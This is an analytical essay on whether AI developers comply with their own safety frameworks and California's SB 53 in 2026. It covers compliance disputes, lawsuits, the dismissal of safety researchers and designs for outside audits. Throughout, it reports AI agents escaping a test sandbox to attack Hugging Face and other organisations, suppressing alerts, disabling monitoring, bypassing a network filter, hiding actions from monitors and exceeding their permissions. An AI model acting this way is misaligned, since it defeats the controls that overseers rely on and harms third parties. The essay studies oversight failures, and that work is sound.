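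The clearest case concerns xAI. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework contained such an exception, the release was an open breach that anyone could find by comparing two documents. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just under the limit. This resembles the pollution readings in Gujarat, but a single result cannot show that anyone adjusted the score.

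Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but whether Google kept that promise depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and the Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google carried out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but the public had no results to read.

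Watchtower does not count the releases on which companies kept their promises, so readers can't calculate a violation rate from it. Its two most detailed disputes are with OpenAI, and the relevant texts in both are public.

### The safeguards that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says only that the company could not rule out that the model was High, because it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, and that OpenAI was treating it as High as a precaution.

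When a model is rated High for cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI, among other things, to have strong safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or disabling their controls. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

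OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

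The words "in conjunction with" appear in a column of the framework that describes the risk, but the next column, where OpenAI lists the safeguards it will require, contains no such condition. A literal reading supports the Midas Project's position.

OpenAI's reading better explains the rule's purpose. The framework describes the danger of a model getting past the company's own controls, and OpenAI linked that danger to long-range autonomy. On that reading, a model without long-range autonomy does not need the safeguard.

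OpenAI's framework lists several claims the company could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement by presenting evidence in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, which the Safety Advisory Group would assess. Instead, OpenAI treated the lack of autonomy as a reason why the requirement did not apply.

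OpenAI would have had difficulty writing a Safeguards Report on the risks of long-range autonomy. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests of this capability and had to rely on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each ability. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. According to the same card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it still making new findings on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This might have counted as a warning, though it does not prove long-range autonomy, because a model that can work for a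 long time on an assigned task may not be able to run an attack without direction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests had not revealed long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The duty covers only "large-scale" internal deployment, and the framework does not define the term. This could still help OpenAI, though OpenAI did not rely on it in its note.

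The Midas Project has the better argument on the text, but no court or official has ruled on it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and careless drafting could plausibly explain the mismatch between the columns. But the company could have amended the framework before the release, as the law allows, and defended the change. Instead, it announced the narrower meaning in the document that introduced the first model to which the duty would have applied.

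### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. The framework divides cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by failing to publish tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models contain no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the framework as an explanation of how its practices align with the law.

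OpenAI's wording is weaker than the accusation implies. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, documents the results in a model report and publishes "details" of its assessments. It did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI reviewed the tiers in private and published enough detail elsewhere.

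The strength of the complaint also varies by risk.

| Risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three, with the top one almost identical to Critical in the Preparedness Framework | A Critical rating |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Three, with the middle one almost identical to High for biology and chemistry | A High rating for biology and chemistry |
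| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier, since none exists |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly labelled exploratory | Results on related behaviour, but no tier |

In the first two rows a reader can work out the missing tier, so its absence matters little, except perhaps for nuclear and radiological weapons. A reader can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. OpenAI did report in its safety overview for Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting round controls. But a reader can't tell from an improvement on the previous model how dangerous the new one is. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the system card also documents that the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to monitor, and OpenAI's middle tier for loss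 of control includes the ability to evade that kind of monitoring.

OpenAI said in the governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. Because SB 53 covers loss of control, a regulator would do better to ask for that estimate than for a tier number. If OpenAI made that estimate before each release, the dispute is about disclosure, but if it did not, the framework describes a procedure the company did not follow.

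The tables in OpenAI's framework describe each tier and give examples but attach no mitigations, although Forlini also reported that each tier commits OpenAI to particular ones. Elsewhere, OpenAI says only that it tailors its measures to a model's capability "as appropriate". The sentence at the centre of the February dispute, which required safeguards against misalignment, does not appear beside the cyber tiers. Gallagher similarly criticises Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, saying it defines risk tiers without binding mitigations.

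### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about the controls

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. AI agents running on these models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's first account, the agents were seeking the answers to the test they were taking. Outside investigators have since examined the agents' behaviour.

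Two months earlier, OpenAI had described its controls in the governance framework. The table compares that description with what OpenAI has acknowledged and with what California alleged in its November lawsuit.

| Stated control | Acknowledged by OpenAI | Alleged by California |
|---|---|---|
| Models run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted outward connections | Agents escaped and reached the internet | OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
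| OpenAI monitors its environments continuously | Its own account, as the state reports it, is that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes in the preceding weeks |
| OpenAI investigates incidents and reports them where the law requires | It published a technical report in August | OpenAI has refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knows about |

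The sandbox's failure does not necessarily mean it was cosmetic, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which a sincere security team can miss. The monitoring failure is harder to excuse, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, by the state's account. But learning of an incident from outside does not in itself breach OpenAI's incident plan, which lists users, regulators and the press among the possible sources of a first report.

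It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI received an alert during those days. If the company did not monitor the test environment, its general statement about continuous monitoring was wrong in an important case. If it had monitoring that nobody watched, that would be closer to a paper system. If staff were watching but the system failed to flag the activity, they may have followed the policy faithfully with a tool that did not work.

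OpenAI had disclosed a related weakness in February, when it wrote that its internal monitoring did not protect against harm. That monitoring covered the company's internal use of its coding tools, so it may not have extended to the July tests. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked in Nolan's report, "so where are the safeguards now". The disputed safeguards might not have stopped the attack, because they were a condition for large-scale internal use and the July models were in a test. But OpenAI's main defence in February was that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and by July its models had operated without direction for days.

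The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had defined a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July models, but he conceded that the wording on severity left room for doubt. Under the second criterion, people could argue about how well Hugging Face had defended itself and whether the agents' strategy was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review.

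The rating mattered because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under that promise, development can resume once the company has merely specified the safeguards, although another part of the framework also requires enough protection to be in place during development. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

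### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running experiments despite evidence that its protections were insufficient. He attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

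The complaint also cites a figure from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Such a count could include both an agent that reached a forbidden website for a second and one that broke into another company. The figure would be more informative if the public knew how many tests OpenAI had run and how many of the 80 cases its own monitoring had caught.

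OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. According to a spokesperson quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A judge can settle that disagreement by examining what the company handed over.

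Bonta's accusation that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while testing them is less damning than it may seem. The Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. This practice is sound if the test environment can contain such a model, so the accusation adds little to the more serious one about the environment.

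IBTimes UK reports that the suit makes two claims, under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, so it does not rest mainly on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as deceptive business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter. The state may prefer the older laws for their remedies. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, it wants the court to make OpenAI hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure test environments.

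The requested fines are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications against it. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. If disclosures like these mainly help the other side in court, OpenAI's lawyers will want fewer of them. Krawiec's critics made the same objection to strict liability, and her proposal to keep some internal findings out of court could apply here too.

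### Other companies

OpenAI has a point when it says other companies have this problem too. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

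If two developers with detailed frameworks both let models escape from hacking tests, the weakness may lie in the frameworks, though that excuses neither company. The frameworks focus far more on what a model can do than on how safely the company tests it. A reviewer could find that both developers ran every test they had promised and still miss that the tests had become dangerous.

The relevant 2026 episodes for Google and Meta concern releases. Google's is the Deep Think dispute. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). The delay counts in Meta's favour because delays cost money, but Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, so he had a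 reason to present his company's own controls as sufficient.

### Pauses, and what caused them

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped profitable work in 2026, which a company with a purely cosmetic compliance system would be expected to avoid if it could. But a stoppage can be credited to a company's framework only if the company would have continued the work without it. The dates below come from company posts and news reports.

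| Action | What had happened shortly before | What the company's framework asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI says it has paused internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | The Hugging Face attack | A halt for Critical models until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| 18 August: OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | The same attack | The same halt, if the models concerned were Critical |
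| 31 August: Anthropic says it has paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins | No unilateral pause, since it had withdrawn that commitment in February |
| By 25 September: OpenAI pauses most other work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent got past a network filter during training | Safeguards during development for Critical models |
| 28 September: the press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, and the September pause | Sufficient safeguards before release |

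The framework and the pressure that followed the attack probably both contributed to the first pause. On the day OpenAI announced the pause, it said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so the framework seems to have shaped the response. But OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier, and any company would have been under pressure to tighten its controls. OpenAI later confirmed the rating, which counts against the suspicion that developers will always avoid an inconvenient finding, although they do have an incentive to avoid one. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

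The training pause looks more like a response to the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, so the pause was temporary. The September pause was broader, but it too came after OpenAI's controls had failed. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

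OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before its commercial release is the best candidate for a decision caused by the company's own tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that behaviour, but it mentions reliable obedience to instructions as one of the claims that could support a model's safety. The people who reviewed GPT-6.1 may have found that they could not make that claim. They may also have reasoned that, days after pausing most of its advanced work, OpenAI could not risk another escape. Minutes of the decision could distinguish the two explanations, particularly if they recorded the failing result before 20 September.

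Anthropic's pause is the hardest to attribute to a written rule, because the company's policy no longer required it to pause. This suggests that a developer can respond to danger without a binding promise, at least when its models have just broken into other people's computers.

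## Testimony from insiders and reviews by outsiders

Minutes of the decisive meetings would settle many of these disputes, but developers rarely publish them. The next best evidence comes from employees who took part and from outsiders whom a company has allowed inside. Employees see more than outsiders, who mostly see what the company has agreed to show them, but a grievance or a loyalty may bias what employees say.

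### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or his delegate decides, and a board committee can review the decision. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, by April 2025 OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under this group and given its chair a one-year term. The company's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, had lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI said the rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But a chair who will need another role in the company next year may hesitate to make enemies there, like the risk directors at HBOS.

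Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, but the company's framework names no decision-maker. On paper, Anthropic's officer has a stronger position than the safety staff at the other two companies, who either only advise or have no stated role in the decision.

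None of this shows the board whether the process works. Jonas Schuett has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function, a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. It could look for weak risk management and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. He accepts that managers could capture this team too.

### David Robinson's account

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In the autumn of 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

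Some of his claims describe what he saw. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. The Indian Express summarises his account of how the company worked as heavy reliance on "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge.

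Other claims are inferences. Robinson concluded that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" and, according to Mint, blamed "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI could rebut the claim about expertise by naming the engineers it has hired from aviation or nuclear power. It would be much harder to prove or disprove that the company takes too little care, since people disagree about how much is enough.

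If he is right, a reviewer could find that staff had followed every step of the framework he drafted in all 12 launches, and the company would still not be safe enough. That would make it mostly a case of a sincere system too weak for its task. Robinson made a similar point about alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend, in a later interview that Mowshowitz quotes: "It's not that we haven't got the resources or we're not trying hard enough". He thinks nobody yet knows how to do it.

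The explanation fits his other criticism less well. The people who run airports and nuclear plants already know how to plan slowly and build in several layers of protection. If OpenAI could do the same but prefers to launch sooner, the obstacle is the company's priorities, not the state of the science.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, had criticized the company's priorities more directly when he left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that it was acceptable for safety work to delay releases. Leike's claim is easier to check than Robinson's, because OpenAI presumably has records of how much computing power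 each team asked for and received.

OpenAI answered Robinson in similar terms. A spokesperson said the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses of August and September support part of this reply, although most of them followed a failure. The spokesperson did not address whether the company lacks people with experience of running dangerous systems.

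Colleagues were divided. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism correct and described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, but argued that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient for the newest models. His testimony is useful because he had not resigned in protest. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, called iterative deployment "a massive success". He argued that if scaling further has become too dangerous, the company will have learned that from releasing its models. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the idea, replied that a company should learn from experience what it cannot learn otherwise. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this gets products out faster without helping the company learn faster.

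Testimony from Anthropic is vaguer. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not say why he was leaving. His letter could describe a company that ignores its own safety policy or one whose staff constantly argue about it. Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several companies, finds a stronger safety culture at Anthropic than elsewhere, but says many people there expect to muddle through because they execute better than their rivals.

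People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. A petition gives a slightly broader picture. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a call for the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier companies. By that estimate, about nine in ten had not signed, though some of them may have agreed but worried about their jobs.

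### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

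The three disputed this in an open letter to the board and OpenAI's safety bodies. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports his reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. According to the letter, Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

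OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI because all three had recently criticised the company or the industry in public. Balesni had written in September that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. But many other employees of AI companies had signed the petition, so criticism alone does not explain why OpenAI chose these three. Their work with outsiders is a more plausible reason. That reason is consistent with a real leak, a sudden tightening of informal rules, or a pretext for removing people who had become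 inconvenient.

These explanations would be easier to tell apart with the written policy at the time, a record of what each researcher opened or shared, and evidence of whether colleagues who had done the same things kept their jobs. OpenAI could show all this to an independent investigator without publishing it.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff. Wang wrote that staff would now conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but that protection does not cover conversations with private evaluators.

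### How to review a company's compliance

Reviewers need employees to speak freely. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) list self-censorship by staff as one obstacle to such reviews, but also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They describe three versions of a compliance review, and the table shows the least and most demanding.

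| Question | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the four biggest accounting firms | Such a firm together with specialists in the subject |
| What do they see? | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls derived from it |
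| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary report |
| What happens after a bad result? | No delay to any action | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The list of controls matters because frameworks are vague. If a company promises to test each model "thoroughly" before release, a reviewer working from that promise alone has to decide what "thoroughly" means. With a list of controls, the reviewer can ask for the dated test results, the name of the person who approved them, and proof that approval came before the release.

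A company with a paper system could easily pass the minimalist review because the reviewer would never speak to the staff who do the tests. The company could then announce the review without disclosing the findings. Homewood and colleagues offer this version as a starting point for cautious companies, and it might lead to something better. Until it does, the announcement could give outsiders unjustified confidence.

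Companies have some reason to be cautious about outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone from Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A company can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised room.

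Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Only an adequacy review would test Robinson's complaint.

### What outsiders found when they got in

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examine internal records of the incident. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the two groups had six days at the company's offices.

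Between 21 July and 11 August, the two organisations also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on devices that stayed in the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

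In three weeks, two researchers found flaws that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed. Nobody could have found them by reading OpenAI's governance framework, which promises continuous monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had removed.

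METR had more time at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It also compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

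Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

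The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR later estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before October 2025. With uncertainty that wide, readers needed the range more than they needed to know whether the best guess was above or below 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

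Anthropic deserves some credit for this episode. It gave METR the document that exposed the difference and let METR publish the criticism, which a company concerned only with appearances would probably not have done. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk. However, METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

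Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help rivals speed up too. That is a reasonable concern, and METR at least had the right to say when its findings depended on something the public could not see. A second evaluator with the same access could check the findings without publishing the evidence.

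### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, at the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

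OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement with four organisations. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

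| Terms | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people with desks and company computers | Six from Apollo for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and two other organisations |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Whatever OpenAI and the assessor agree each study needs, such as source code or unfinished models |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages, and restricted contact with staff |
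| Publication | No company veto over findings, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Public reports, with Apollo also free to explain the limits on its work |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may discourage an engineer who has just seen the company dismiss three colleagues from speaking.

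OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Narrow studies also have advantages, since an assessor with six weeks and a precise question about alignment tests may learn more than one with a desk and no particular task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations and the value of the work, but argues that it does not meet Altman's September pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later that month, without mentioning the pledge.

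### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it also needs for its own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

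The developers still choose their evaluators. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its pool of evaluators. One of their study's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small the field is. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

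SB 53 does not require an audit, so it does not say who would select or pay an auditor. A state that makes audits compulsory has to decide each of these questions separately. It could pay auditors from a fee on every developer, yet still let each company pick the most lenient one from an approved list. It could also appoint the auditors but let the company decide what they can inspect. Under the present voluntary arrangements, a developer can respond to a harsh report by offering narrower access next time, and the public may never find out unless the evaluator has kept the right to disclose the terms of its access.

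## Which observable signs would reveal decoupling in an AI developer

The US Department of Justice has published questions for federal prosecutors to ask about an American company's compliance programme when they investigate it for a crime. These questions also suit an AI developer. Prosecutors can subpoena the emails, minutes and test logs needed to answer them, but evaluators have to negotiate with the developer for access, and the public cannot demand most of these records.

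### How prosecutors look for a paper programme

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor. Prosecutors ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, because the company may have repaired it in between.

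The US Department of Justice wants prosecutors to recognise what it calls a "paper program", and much of the evidence it tells them to look for is about what has happened at the company. Prosecutors ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, how often those staff leave, and why managers have refused their requests for money. They also compare the pay and rank of compliance staff with those of staff in other departments, and ask whether senior managers are present when compliance staff meet the board.

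Another sign is a commercial target that staff cannot reach without breaking the rules. Wells Fargo's employees opened fake accounts for customers even though head office had trained them extensively and told them not to. According to Haugh's *‘Cadillac Compliance’ Breakdown*, early reports blamed an aggressive sales culture, and the bank fired more than 5,000 people. An AI developer's launch plan can reveal a similar conflict before a reviewer sees any test results, for example if the promised tests take four weeks and the plan allows ten days.

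When someone at a company has committed a crime, prosecutors ask how the company found out. If its compliance programme caught the misconduct early enough for the company to correct and report it, they treat this as a strong sign that the programme was working. They also look for missed chances to catch it earlier, such as an audit report or a complaint that nobody followed up.

In December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the new guidance supplements the 2024 guidance, keeps its three main questions and creates no new legal duties. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and were warned about, and of what the AI system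 did. For example, if a company chose an arrangement under which its AI supplier stores no prompts or outputs, prosecutors would ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks.

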